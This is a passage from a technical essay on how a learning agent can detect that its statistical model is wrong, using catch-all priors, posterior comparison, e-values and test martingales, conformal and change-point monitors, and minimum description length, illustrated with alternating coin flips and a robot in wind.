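Suppose the agent assigns 99% probability to its usual family of coins and 1% to the catch-all, then sees 100 alternating flips. If the catch-all makes all sequences equally probable, its probability rises to about 7.5%. If it gives each flip a 90% chance of repeating the last, its probability falls practically to zero. If even a millionth of the catch-all's weight is on strict alternation, its probability rises practically to 100%. The same evidence can therefore make the agent almost certain of its usual model or lead it to abandon that model, depending on how it defines the catch-all.

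The agent can still compare its named hypotheses with one another, because the catch-all's likelihood cancels out of their ratios. Without that likelihood, though, it can't calculate how probable any of them is overall. Gelman and Shalizi add that including the missing likelihood, if it could be calculated, would generally change the posterior substantially.

Earman also worried that if a new theory's prior has to come out of the catch-all's share, each wave of new theories will get a smaller share than the last, until a new theory has little chance however good it is.

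### Dropping a prior after a surprise

The economist Pietro Ortoleva proposed a rule in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm* (2012) for agents that sometimes abandon their prior altogether. The agent has several possible priors, a weight $\rho(\pi)$ for each prior $\pi$, and a threshold $\varepsilon$. It starts with the prior that has the most weight. When an event $A$ occurs, it looks up the probability that its current prior gave to $A$. If this was above $\varepsilon$, the agent updates by Bayes' rule as usual. Otherwise it reconsiders, and picks the prior that maximises

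$$\rho(\pi)\,\pi(A)$$

It then updates the chosen prior on $A$. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the agent departs from Bayes' rule only after events it had considered impossible, for which Bayes' rule is undefined.

For example, an agent might give a weight of 0.99 to a prior on which flips are independent, and 0.01 to one on which the result has a fixed but unknown chance of switching after each flip, with all values of that chance equally likely. Let $\varepsilon$ be 0.001. The first prior gives 99 switches in 100 flips a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-31}$, far below the threshold. The second gives it 1/100, so the agent strongly favors the second prior despite its low initial weight. After updating, the agent is 99% sure that the next flip will be another switch.

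A fair coin gives every particular sequence of 100 flips a probability of about $10^{-30}$, so an agent that applied the rule's threshold to the exact sequence would reconsider after any data at all. The agent has to apply the threshold to a broader event, such as "at least 99 switches", and choosing that event poses much the same difficulty as choosing a statistic for a predictive check. The replacement prior must also already be on the agent's list. An agent that had never considered dependence between flips would notice the surprise but have no better prior to switch to.

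### Comparing two posteriors

Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, test a model without a hand-picked statistic or a list of alternatives. They compute two different posteriors from the same hypotheses and see whether they make the same predictions. Each is a distribution $Q$ over hypotheses that trades off fit to the data against closeness to the prior $P$. The ordinary posterior is the $Q$ that minimises

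$$-\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}\left[\ln P(y_i \mid h)\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

and the prediction-oriented posterior is the one that minimises

$$-\sum_i \ln \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q}\left[P(y_i \mid h)\right] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)$$

with natural logarithms throughout. The only difference is the order of the average and the logarithm. The first formula averages the scores of individual hypotheses, so with enough data the best single hypothesis wins. The second scores the averaged forecast, so a mixture can win if it predicts better than any of its members.

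Suppose the agent whose two candidate coins are both wrong sees 55 heads in 100 flips of a fair coin. Its ordinary posterior then predicts heads with a probability of 75%. The prediction-oriented posterior gives the 75% coin a weight of about 60% and the 25% coin about 40%, so it predicts heads with a probability of about 55%. If either candidate were the true coin, the two predictions would soon agree.

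Liu and colleagues test whether a gap is larger than chance would produce by simulating data sets from the fitted model, computing both posteriors for each, and comparing the simulated gaps with the real one. In three small regression problems, the real gap was far outside the simulated range when the assumed curve had the wrong shape. The test's power rose with more data and fell with more parameters. For models that are linear in their parameters, Liu and colleagues also prove that the false-alarm rate is correct in large samples under certain conditions.

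The repeated fitting takes too much computation for some models. In a simulated seismic survey that mapped underground wave speeds from 256 travel times between 16 sensors, the two posteriors were only compared by eye, which takes about twice the computation of an ordinary analysis. The two maps were almost identical when the model had the correct sensor positions. They clearly differed when the positions were wrong, and the ordinary posterior was then overconfident near the sensors.

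The method assumes that observations are independent once the parameters are known, but the flips in the alternating-coin example are not. Both posteriors give every flip a 50% chance of heads, so the method finds no gap between them. Mixing coins of different biases doesn't help, because for a single flip any such mixture is equivalent to one coin. As Liu and colleagues note, a posterior predictive check doesn't need the independence assumption. However, it finds the alternation only if the agent thinks to count switches between heads and tails.

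## Frequentist tests that run while the agent acts

The predictive checks described so far examine a complete data set. An acting agent keeps receiving data and needs to find errors early, so it has reason to test its model after every step. Ordinary p-values don't allow this, because a test at the 5% level rejects a true model 5% of the time only if the tester fixes the amount of data in advance and runs the test once.

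Suppose an agent tests whether a coin is fair after every 100 flips and stops at the first p-value below 0.05. If the coin is fair, the probability of a false alarm is 5% at the first test but about 19% by the tenth. Ten independent tests would give 40%, but these tests share much of their data. If the agent never stops testing, a false alarm is certain, because the gap between heads and tails, measured in standard deviations, eventually exceeds any fixed limit. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) links much of the recent reproducibility crisis in science to practices like this.

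The agent could make the threshold stricter at each look, for example 2.5% at the first, 1.25% at the second and so on, so that the total stays at 5%. But by the tenth look the p-value would have to be below 0.005%, and an agent that looks after every step would soon be unable to reject anything.

### Betting against a model

An e-value is a non-negative score whose expected value is at most 1 if the tested model is true. A large e-value is therefore evidence against the model. The easiest way to get one is to bet. A bettor starts with one unit of money and, before each observation, announces by how much each possible outcome will multiply its wealth. The bet is fair if the expected multiplier, according to the model, is at most 1. The wealth after $n$ observations is the product of the multipliers so far:

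$$W_n = e_1 \times e_2 \times \dots \times e_n$$

This running wealth is a test martingale, or a supermartingale if some of the bets are worse than fair. If the model is true, the bettor can't expect to make money, whatever its strategy.

The alarm rule follows from a result that Jean Ville published in 1939. Suppose the bettor stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. Stopping is just another strategy, so if the model is true, the expected final wealth is still at most 1. But if the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$ with probability $p$, the expected final wealth is at least $p/\alpha$. So $p$ is at most $\alpha$. The argument works for a run of any length, which gives Ville's inequality:

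$$P(W_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n) \le \alpha$$

An agent that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it checks the wealth after every step and never stops testing.

For example, a bettor who doubts that a coin is fair might stake everything on each flip differing from the one before. If the flips alternate, the bettor's wealth doubles with each bet, growing from 1 to 32 after six flips. A fair coin would produce five switches in a row with probability 1/32, the highest probability the inequality allows. But the bettor loses everything the first time a flip repeats, so a more cautious bet is usually better.

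### Universal inference and the alternating coin

The agent in the alternating-coin example allows any fixed bias $\theta$, not just 1/2, so a bet against its whole hypothesis space has to be fair for every $\theta$. Suppose a bet multiplies the bettor's wealth by $a$ if the next flip is heads and by $b$ if it is tails. Fairness requires

$$\theta a + (1-\theta)b \le 1$$

for every $\theta$ between 0 and 1. With $\theta$ close to 1 this forces $a$ to be at most 1, and with $\theta$ close to 0 it does the same to $b$, so the bettor can never gain. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021), in *Testing exchangeability*, prove that the only test martingale against this hypothesis space is one that stays at 1 forever.

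The solution is to run a separate bettor against each bias and go by the wealth of the poorest. Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, give a general recipe for scores of this kind. The numerator is the probability that some rival forecaster gave to the data in advance, and the denominator is the highest probability that any hypothesis in the tested space gives to the same data:

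$$E_n = \frac{P_{\text{rival}}(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{\max_\theta\, \theta^{h}(1-\theta)^{t}}$$

If the true bias is $\theta^*$, the denominator is at least as large as the probability under $\theta^*$, so the score never exceeds the wealth of the bettor playing against $\theta^*$. That wealth is a test martingale, so Ville's inequality limits false alarms here too. Replacing the maximum in the denominator with an average over the biases would make the denominator smaller, and the guarantee would no longer hold for each bias separately.

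For a rival, take a forecaster that lets each flip depend on the last. It gives the first flip a probability of 1/2. After that, it assumes that tails follows heads with some unknown probability $p$ and that heads follows tails with some unknown probability $q$, and it treats all values of both as equally likely. The first ten flips, HTHTHTHTHT, contain five changes from heads to tails and four from tails to heads, so the rival gives them the probability

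$$\frac12 \int_0^1 p^5\,dp \int_0^1 q^4\,dq = \frac12 \cdot \frac16 \cdot \frac15 = \frac{1}{60}$$

The best independent coin is the fair one, which gives them a probability of 1/1,024. The score is 1,024/60, or 17.1. After the eleventh flip the rival's probability is 1/72, and the best independent coin, now with a bias of 6/11, gives the sequence about 1/1,957. The score is 27.2, so a 5% alarm sounds at flip 11. By flip 100 the score is about $2.5 \times 10^{26}$. (Its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits by which the rival's codelength is shorter than the best coin's.)

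Any weighting of $p$ and $q$ keeps the guarantee, and the choice affects only how soon the alarm triggers. Ramdas and colleagues use one that puts more weight near 0 and 1. Its score is about 34 at flip 10, so the alarm triggers one flip earlier. A rival model that assigned probability 1 to the exact sequence from the start would trigger the alarm at flip 5.

The bettor still has to look for the right kind of pattern. Ramdas and colleagues show that the score tends to zero if the sequence is HHTTHHTT..., because heads and tails are each followed by heads half the time, as with a fair coin. A rival that lets each flip depend on the last two would raise the alarm at flip 15. The agent can also divide its money among rivals with longer and longer memories, though detection then takes a few more flips. This is an advantage over choosing a statistic for a predictive check, since the agent can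 hedge over many kinds of error without losing control of false alarms. But no score can detect every departure from independent flips with a fixed bias. If only the first flip had a different bias, no amount of later data would reveal it.

The score sometimes detects errors it wasn't designed for. In one simulation by Ramdas and colleagues, a coin landed heads 10% of the time for 5,000 flips and 40% of the time for the next 5,000. No flip depended on the one before, yet the score rose past $10^{20}$ after the change. Across all 10,000 flips, heads came up at a higher rate after heads than after tails, because most of the heads were in the second half, where the next flip was also more likely to be heads.

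Universal inference needs few assumptions, but the agent must keep recomputing the best-fitting member of its hypothesis space, which can be hard for a complicated model. Wasserman and colleagues note that an upper limit on the probability this member gives the data is enough. The method can also be less precise than a specialised one. When they estimated many averages at once with a version that splits the data in two, the region of plausible values had about twice the radius of the standard one.

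### A robot in the wind

A robot's model often gives a range for each probability, because its designers learned the probabilities from limited data. Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues study monitors for such models in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026). In their running example, a robot on a line of cells tries to move left or right and sometimes slips the other way. The model gives each move a probability of success between 0.65 and 0.85. But a wind that the model doesn't include blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left only 55%.

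Suppose that whenever the robot tries to move right, the bettor's wealth is multiplied by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if the robot slips. The highest expected multiplier that the model allows is

$$0.85 \times 1.1 + 0.15 \times 0.4 = 0.995$$

so the bet is fair. In the real wind, the logarithm of the wealth grows on average by

$$0.95 \ln 1.1 + 0.05 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.045$$

per move. The alarm needs a growth of $\ln 20$, or about 3.0, so it comes after about 67 moves to the right. The best bet divides each outcome's true probability by the closest probability that the model allows. It pays 1.12 for a success and 0.33 for a slip, and needs about 59 moves. A greedier bet that pays 1.18 for a success and nothing for a slip has a higher expected payoff, but it goes bankrupt at the first slip.

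Simple betting works here, although it failed against the coin of unknown bias, because this model allows the probability of success to be anywhere in its range at every step. The coin's bias is unknown but has to stay the same, and a bettor who must offer a fair bet on each flip separately can't exploit that. Kurečka and colleagues prove that for models like the robot's, betting loses nothing. Take any monitor whose probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. Some betting monitor with the same guarantee raises the alarm at least as early on every history that the model allows. (The theorem covers models in which the allowed distributions at each step form a convex polytope, which includes all models that give ranges.)

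The theorem doesn't say which bets to use, and this makes a large difference. On a line of 13 cells, with a robot that tried to move left 90% of the time, Kurečka and colleagues compared monitors that learned their bets from different information:

| What the bets depend on | Average steps before the alarm |
|---|---|
| The true probabilities, known in advance | 130 |
| The robot's position and where it lands | 350 |
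| Only the probabilities that the model predicted | 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for every cell and action | 2,100 |

The monitor with separate estimates could in principle find the best bets, but it has to learn about the same wind again in every cell. The monitor that uses only predicted probabilities has much less to learn, but it doesn't distinguish left from right. When the robot tries each direction half the time, it slips on 45% of its moves to the left and 5% of its moves to the right, or 25% overall. This is exactly the middle of the model's range, so although the model is wrong about every move, its errors cancel out in the overall rate and the monitor never gains any evidence. The head count had the same problem with the alternating coin.

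Averaging can hide errors on real robots too. In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) built agents that retrain themselves when their world model's prediction error moves more than three standard deviations from its running average. They give no limit on how often this rule raises false alarms. When they put socks on the rear wheels of a model car, its reward fell by about 20% because it sometimes spun out in corners. The world model's prediction error jumped for the car's turning rate but barely moved when averaged over all the car's measurements.

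To avoid relying on one bet, Kurečka and colleagues divide the starting money among 300 randomly drawn betting rules. The total is always at least 1/300 of what the best rule alone would have earned, so once that rule's wealth is growing exponentially, dividing the money delays the alarm by only a limited time. They tested this on 925 combinations of model and environment, covering 23 environments, with 300 runs per combination. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in all 148 combinations where the model was right or its ranges included the truth. For the other combinations, they considered only runs in which a monitor given the truth raised an alarm. The mixture of rules failed to raise an alarm within 10,000 steps in 5.0% of these runs, compared with 15.8% for a monitor that used only the predicted probabilities and 21.5% for one that learned every transition separately.

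### Asking only whether new data resemble old data

These monitors need a model that outputs probabilities. Many deployed systems don't provide usable probabilities, so engineers often test the weaker claim that the data are exchangeable. Data are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally probable, as with independent draws from one fixed distribution.

A conformal test martingale bets against this claim. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the usual construction. A scoring function measures how strange each observation is, for example by the size of the prediction error. The conformal p-value of a new observation is the share of all scores so far, including its own, that are at least as high, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bettor can then multiply its wealth at each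 step by

$$1 + \varepsilon\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

with $\varepsilon = -1$ to bet on low p-values, 1 to bet on high ones, or 0 to sit out. The average multiplier is 1 if the p-values are evenly spread, so Ville's inequality applies and the agent can use the same alarm rule.

The method can detect the alternating coin. If heads counts as stranger than tails, in the long run heads always gets a p-value below about 1/2 and tails gets one above it. A bettor who alternates between betting on low and high p-values gets rich. Making the same bet every time gains nothing, because the p-values are evenly spread overall. This doesn't contradict the result that no test martingale can beat the coin of unknown bias. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) explains that the bettor here sees only the p-values, which contain less information than the data, and this makes more bets fair.

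Exchangeable data produce evenly spread p-values, but data that aren't exchangeable can produce them too. In an example by Hallberg Szabadváry, a forecaster predicts $y$ from $x$. Both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 1/2, so the best prediction of $y$ is $x/2$. The strangeness score comes from the true probability density of $y$ given $x$. When the means of $x$ and $y$ both moved to 2, the martingale rose above $10^{255}$. When they moved to 20 and 10, a much larger change, it didn't rise. In that case $y$ was still $x/2$ plus the same noise, so the scores kept the same distribution and no bet on the p-values could have detected the change.

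The forecaster's predictions were also as accurate as before, so missing this change did them no harm. But a robot might use the same model for other purposes, and an $x$ of 20 could mean that the robot had left the building. Hallberg Szabadváry suggests adding a score for how far the data are from their usual average, which would detect this change, though perhaps not others.

A more basic difficulty is that an agent's data are often not exchangeable even when nothing is wrong. A robot's position depends on where it was a moment ago, so its movement alone may trigger an alarm.

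### Changes that come late

Conformal p-values compare each new observation with all earlier ones, including those that arrived after a change, so a failure looks more normal the longer it lasts. Suppose a robot has recorded 1,000 ordinary prediction errors when a sensor fails, and every later error is larger than those 1,000. The first p-value after the failure is below 0.001. After another 1,000 errors, half of the comparison data come from the broken sensor, and the next p-value could be anywhere from 0 to about 0.5.

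The agent can avoid this by comparing new data only with a fixed reference set from before deployment. But a finite reference set represents normal conditions imperfectly, so a bettor might profit from its errors even if nothing has changed. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, build on a method that prevents this by deducting a small amount from every bet. With 1,000 reference observations and a 95% confidence band, the bettor gains on average only if the p-values' mean is more than about 0.04 away from 1/2, so the monitor can't detect smaller shifts. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) instead calculates exactly how probable each rank would be, given the earlier ranks, if nothing had changed. The bettor then bets directly against these probabilities.

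Even with a good reference set, a bettor can lose most of its wealth before the change happens. Suppose it is testing a fair coin and always stakes 10% of its wealth on heads. After 1,000 flips with 500 heads, it has less than 1% of its starting wealth left. If someone then swaps in a two-headed coin, the bettor needs 85 heads in a row to reach 20 times its starting wealth. If the swap came after 10,000 flips with 5,000 heads, it would need about 560.

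The agent does better if it splits the money into equal shares for 100,000 possible starting times. It holds each share in cash until its starting time, then bets the whole share on heads at every flip. The share that starts right after the swap doubles with every flip, so the total reaches 20 within 21 flips of the swap, whether the swap came after 1,000 flips or 10,000.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that an ordinary conformal martingale's delay in detecting a change can grow in proportion to the length of the normal period before it. With restarts, the delay grows only with the logarithm of that length, and they show that no method with the same limit on false alarms can do much better when the change comes late. In experiments with corrupted images, Liu, Prinster and Orabona's restarting method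 detected changes that came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal samples two to five times as fast as earlier methods.

An agent that limits its chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5% must respond more slowly the longer it has run. It can instead limit how often false alarms occur, for example to one every 10,000 steps on average. The delay then depends on the logarithm of 10,000 and not on the agent's age, but a false alarm is certain eventually. This seems better when an alarm only prompts the agent to check again. If the alarm shuts down a factory, the stricter limit may be worth the delay.

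### A learner that supplies its own test scores

An agent that keeps learning could use its own recent prediction errors as strangeness scores. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Premise Is the Problem*, using forecasting models that predict 96 steps ahead. A small adaptive filter corrects the forecasts as results come in, and a conformal martingale monitors the filter's errors.

Two forecasts made one step apart cover 95 of the same 96 future values. Their errors are nearly identical, so one stretch of bad luck looks like many independent surprises. To isolate this effect, Han and colleagues simulated a correct model in an unchanging world. The martingale crossed the 5% alarm level in 2 or 3 of 60 runs when each forecast had fresh data, about what Ville's inequality allows, but in 58 or 59 of 60 when consecutive forecasts shared data. Using only forecasts made 96 steps apart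 restored the guarantee for the correct model. On real data such as weather and traffic records, keeping only every 96th score cut the alarm rate from roughly 65% to roughly 4%.

Learning can also suppress alarms that should sound. After a lasting change, the filter adapted within 96 steps and its errors returned to normal, so its monitor had little to detect. The original model did not adapt and kept making larger errors. An agent that learns should therefore keep a frozen copy of its earlier model to test against, even if it no longer uses that copy to make decisions. It should also test how it responds to alarms, because some of the automatic repairs that Han and colleagues tried, such as resetting the filter, acted too often on clean data or led to further failures.

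### What an alarm leaves open

When the wealth reaches 20, the agent has good evidence that some part of the tested claim is false, but the wealth doesn't show which part. In the windy world, the cause could be wind, a worn motor or a tilted floor. The bettor's wins give a hint, since they came when the robot ended up further to the right than expected.

The size of the prediction error is an even poorer guide. *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that plan with a frozen world model while a fault changes the commands sent to their motors. The total prediction error combines the effect of the fault with the model's own mistakes. A fault can make the error smaller by cancelling one of those mistakes, or by making the robot move less, because small movements are easier to predict.

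They diagnosed the fault by assuming it was one of a few types, such as a rotation or a rescaling of the commands. For each type, they used the world model to work out how the fault would change its predictions and compared this with the observed errors. On a real robot arm, this identified a shift in the base joint that none of the joint sensors registered. Correcting for the shift cut the arm's error in reaching a target from about 36 millimetres to between 3 and 5.5. The method can identify only the types of fault it is given, so a fault of another kind might go unnoticed or be mistaken for one of them.

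An alarm also doesn't show that the error matters. If the best available bet gains just 0.001 bits per step, the wealth reaches 20 after about 4,300 steps, so an agent that runs long enough will eventually reject almost any model that makes exact predictions. Predicting ranges instead helps because designers can then specify in advance which errors they can tolerate. Even so, the ranges describe probabilities rather than consequences, which depend on the agent's plan. For example, the wind might ruin a plan to go left but help a plan to go right.

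Prinster and colleagues try to separate harmful changes from harmless ones. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, and its patients become younger on average. An ordinary conformal martingale may raise an alarm, even though young patients are easier to predict and the model handles them well. Their method reweights the old data to match the new mix of patients, and raises an alarm only if the predictions still look wrong. A second martingale tracks only the patients' ages. If the main alarm sounds and this one doesn't, the likely cause is a change in how age relates to sepsis, such as a new strain that is severe in children. If the ages have also shifted, the new patients may simply be too different from the old ones for reweighting to work.

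If the test raises no alarm, the agent learns only that its bets have not yet produced enough evidence against the model. The model may be right, the bets may have relied on the wrong features, or the agent may never have collected the data that would show the error.

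## Description length as a sign that the model is missing something

A bettor who gets rich betting against a model has found a pattern that the model lacks. Someone who knows the pattern can also store the data in less space. For example, "alternate heads and tails 10,000 times" is much shorter than a list of the flips. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, bases a theory of learning on this link between patterns and compression. Under MDL, each model is treated as a code, and the best model is the one that describes the data in the fewest bits. A model that misses some structure in the data produces longer descriptions than necessary.

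A code gives each possible data set $x$ its own string of bits. If no string is the beginning of another, the lengths $L(x)$ obey the Kraft inequality:

$$\sum_x 2^{-L(x)} \le 1$$

A code can't give short strings to everything, and this is the same limit that stops a forecaster from giving high probability to everything. Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* that any probability distribution $P$ has a code whose lengths are $-\log_2 P(x)$, up to rounding. A model's codelength is therefore its total log-loss from predicting the data one observation at a time.

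MDL doesn't assume that any model is true, and Rissanen thought the notion of a true model misguided. This suits an agent whose hypothesis space probably leaves out the truth. But a codelength by itself is little evidence that a model is wrong. The agent uses about one bit to encode each of the alternating flips, as it expects, so it can't notice anything wrong until it has a second code that uses fewer bits.

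### Four codes for one family of coins

Each hypothesis in a hypothesis space gives its own code, and the agent learns which one suits the data only after seeing the data. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) describes several ways to combine a family of hypotheses into one code. Four of them are easy to try on 100 alternating coin flips, using the family of hypotheses that treat the flips as independent.

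A two-part code first names a hypothesis, then encodes the data using that hypothesis. If the agent lists nine possible coin biases from 0.1 to 0.9, naming the fair coin takes $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2 bits, and encoding 100 flips takes another 100 bits. A finer list might contain a better fit, but each entry would take more bits to name.

A mixture code uses the Bayesian agent's overall forecast, and with a uniform prior it needs 103.0 bits.

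The normalised maximum likelihood code, or NML, starts from the highest probability that any hypothesis gives to the data. These maximum probabilities add up to more than 1 over all possible data sets, so the code divides by their sum:

$$P_{\mathrm{NML}}(x) = \frac{\max_\theta P_\theta(x)}{\sum_{y} \max_\theta P_\theta(y)}$$

For 100 flips the sum is about 13.2, so the code always uses $\log_2 13.2$, or 3.7 bits, more than the best coin in hindsight. This excess is called regret. As *Theory as data compression* (2026) notes, no code has a smaller worst-case regret. The uniform mixture has a regret of 3.0 bits on the alternating flips, but 6.7 bits on 100 heads in a row.

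A sequential code encodes each flip using a bias estimated from the flips before it. Grünwald and Roos suggest estimating the probability of heads as $(h + \tfrac12)/(n+1)$ after $h$ heads in $n$ flips, which gives 103.7 bits. The raw frequency of heads wouldn't work, because if the sequence began with a run of heads, the first tail would have probability zero and an infinite codelength.

An agent can compute a sequential code as it acts, and a mixture code if it can do the averaging. With the usual two-part code, it has to wait for all the data before choosing a hypothesis. With NML, it generally has to know in advance how much data there will be. In Grünwald and Roos's example, two heads in a row have an NML probability of 0.400 if the plan is to flip a coin twice, but about 0.397 if the plan is to flip it three times. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*,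 find that because of this dependence on the planned amount of data, NML codes generally can't serve as betting scores that stay valid no matter when the agent stops, whereas sequential codes can.

Sequential codes can need more bits to learn a parameter when the model is wrong. Learning one parameter normally adds about $\tfrac12 \log_2 n$ bits to the code length, or 5 bits for 1,000 observations. But if the model assumes that measurements have variance 1 and the true variance is 9, it adds nine times as many, about 45 bits. Grünwald and Roos report that no estimator confined to the model family can avoid this increase in general. Making each prediction slightly more spread out than the family allows does avoid it.

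### The price of a wider class

All four codes need between 103 and 104 bits for the 100 alternating flips, and the best single coin needs 100. The earlier betting rival used a wider class of models, in which each flip can depend on the one before. The mixture over that class gives the flips a probability of 1/5,100, which is a codelength of 12.3 bits. Treating the flips as independent therefore adds about 90 bits to the codelength.

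If the agent can choose among classes after seeing the data, the description length must also include the bits needed to name its choice. Suppose the agent gives the class that remembers the last $m$ flips a prior weight of $1/((m+1)(m+2))$. These weights sum to one, and the number of bits needed to name a class is minus the base-2 logarithm of its weight.

| Memory | Bits to name the class | Bits for 100 alternating flips | Average bits for 100 fair flips |
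|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 103.0 | 102.3 |
| One flip | 2.6 | 12.3 | 103.6 |
| Ten flips | 7.0 | 21.0 | 100.3 |

Including the bits needed to name the model, a model with a memory of one flip describes the alternating sequence in 14.9 bits, far fewer than the other models need. For fair flips, the independent-coin model gives the shortest description at 103.3 bits, compared with 106.2 for a memory of one flip and 107.4 for a memory of ten.

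If the agent didn't count the bits needed to name the model class, a memory of ten would have given the shortest description of the fair flips. This class has 1,024 unknown probabilities, one for each possible run of ten flips, but the same run rarely appears twice in 100 flips. The model therefore almost always gives heads its default probability of 1/2, which happens to be right. With much more data, learning each probability would add about $\tfrac12 \log_2 n$ bits to the description. In a small sample, counting the bits that name the class stops the agent from widening its model for no reason.

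### The no-hypercompression inequality

An agent can test a distribution $P$ by comparing its code length for the data with that of a rival distribution $Q$ fixed in advance. If $P$ is true, the probability that $Q$'s code is shorter than $P$'s by $b$ bits or more is at most $2^{-b}$, so the agent has more reason to doubt $P$ as the saving grows.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let $A$ be the collection of data sets on which $Q$ saves at least $b$ bits. For every $x$ in $A$, $-\log_2 Q(x) \le -\log_2 P(x) - b$, which means that $P(x) \le 2^{-b}\,Q(x)$. Adding these up gives

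$$P(A) = \sum_{x \in A} P(x) \le 2^{-b} \sum_{x \in A} Q(x) \le 2^{-b}$$

because the probabilities under $Q$ sum to at most 1. The size of the data set doesn't matter, and neither does the quality of the rival. (The number $2^b$ is an e-value.)

The agent has to fix the rival before seeing the data, because otherwise it could choose a code that gives the data probability 1. Counting the bits needed to name the class solves this problem for a list of rivals, because the list and the lengths of the names together form one code that the agent could have written down beforehand.

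The inequality for a family's mixture code doesn't hold for each bias separately, so universal inference uses the best single coin instead. For example, the uniform mixture needs 6.7 bits to encode 100 flips of a coin that always lands heads, while a rival that predicts only heads needs none. The rival is then certain to save more than 6 bits, even though the coin belongs to the family. Against the best single coin, the saving on the alternating flips is 100 minus 14.9, or 85.1 bits, and the probability of saving that much is at most about $2 \times 10^{-26}$ for any coin with independent flips. Grünwald and Roos describe a less wasteful method, which chooses the prior on the tested family to suit the rival so that the inequality holds for every member.

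### Typical data and the shortest program

A file compressor can serve as a rival to the agent's model, and it can find patterns the agent never thought of. The most general rival would be the shortest computer program that prints the data, $x$. The length of that program, $K(x)$, is the Kolmogorov complexity of $x$. It depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a constant that is the same for all data.

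In 1974 Andrey Kolmogorov proposed using this measure to judge a model against a single data set, without assuming that anything is random. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, worked out the theory. Their models are finite sets of possible data. A set $S$ treats all its members alike, so picking out one of them takes $\log_2 |S|$ bits. The randomness deficiency of $x$ in $S$ is the number of these bits that a clever program could save:

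$$\delta(x \mid S) = \log_2 |S| - K(x \mid S)$$

Here $K(x \mid S)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ given $S$ as input. If the deficiency is near zero, $x$ is a typical member of $S$, and no simple feature distinguishes it from the others. At most a fraction $2^{-d}$ of the members have a deficiency of $d$ or more. This is the no-hypercompression inequality again, with shortest programs as the alternative code.

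Picking out one sequence from all 100-flip sequences with 50 heads normally takes 96.3 bits. If a program that prints alternating flips takes 20 bits in some language, the alternating sequence has a deficiency of at least 76 bits. The agent doesn't have to guess that the flips depend on each other, because the definition of deficiency covers every pattern that a program can express.

Kolmogorov's structure function describes how well the agent can do with a limited budget for describing its model:

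$$h_x(\alpha) = \min_S \{\log_2 |S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le \alpha\}$$

Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the lowest deficiency available within a budget of $\alpha$ bits is

$$h_x(\alpha) + \alpha - K(x)$$

up to terms that grow with the logarithm of the data's length. So within any budget, a model that gives the shortest two-part description is also one for which the data are nearly as typical as possible. As *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* points out, this holds whether or not the process that produced the data is among the models.

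They also show that $h_x(\alpha) + \alpha$ can take almost any shape, as long as it never rises as $\alpha$ increases. For long alternating data, the deficiency stays high until the budget is just large enough to express "alternate", and then it drops to almost nothing. An agent that has tried many small extensions without success therefore can't conclude that the next one will fail too.

No program can compute $K(x)$ for every $x$. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity above a million bits. That string would then have a description far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

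The agent can still run all programs in parallel and record each shorter description it finds. Each one sets a lower bound on a given model's deficiency. The agent may therefore discover that its model is missing something, but it can never prove that the deficiency is small, because a shorter program might still be running.

The lowest deficiency within a budget is even harder to compute, and no algorithm can approach it steadily from either above or below. Vereshchagin and Vitányi don't see this as a serious loss, because the search for short descriptions still leads to the best model, and they would rather have the model than a number measuring its fit. But an agent needs that number to decide whether to look beyond its current models.

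### A lucky classifier

The shortest code can also lead an agent to the wrong hypothesis. Grünwald and Langford prove in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* that when there are infinitely many hypotheses, this can continue no matter how much data the agent gets.

The learner has to predict a label, 0 or 1, from an endless list of features, and each of its classifiers copies one feature. The one good classifier is wrong 20% of the time, and the bad ones are all wrong more often. Suppose 70% of the examples are hard. Each bad classifier guesses at random on the hard examples and is always right on the easy ones, so it is wrong 35% of the time.

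After $n$ examples, about $0.7n$ have been hard. Among the first $2^{0.7n}$ bad classifiers, there is probably one that has guessed every hard example correctly. Naming it takes about $0.7n$ bits, and no more are needed to correct mistakes. The good classifier takes few bits to name, but describing which 20% of its predictions were wrong takes about $0.72n$ bits. MDL therefore picks the lucky classifier, which will be wrong on 35% of future examples. As more data arrives, that classifier makes mistakes, but by then MDL can pick another bad classifier that has guessed correctly on all the data so far.

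In problems of this kind, MDL's error rate can exceed that of the best available classifier by up to about 16 percentage points. Full Bayesian updating, which averages over the classifiers, can also stay worse than the best one forever. Grünwald and Langford prove that its gap can reach nearly 6 points and suspect that the true maximum is as large as MDL's.

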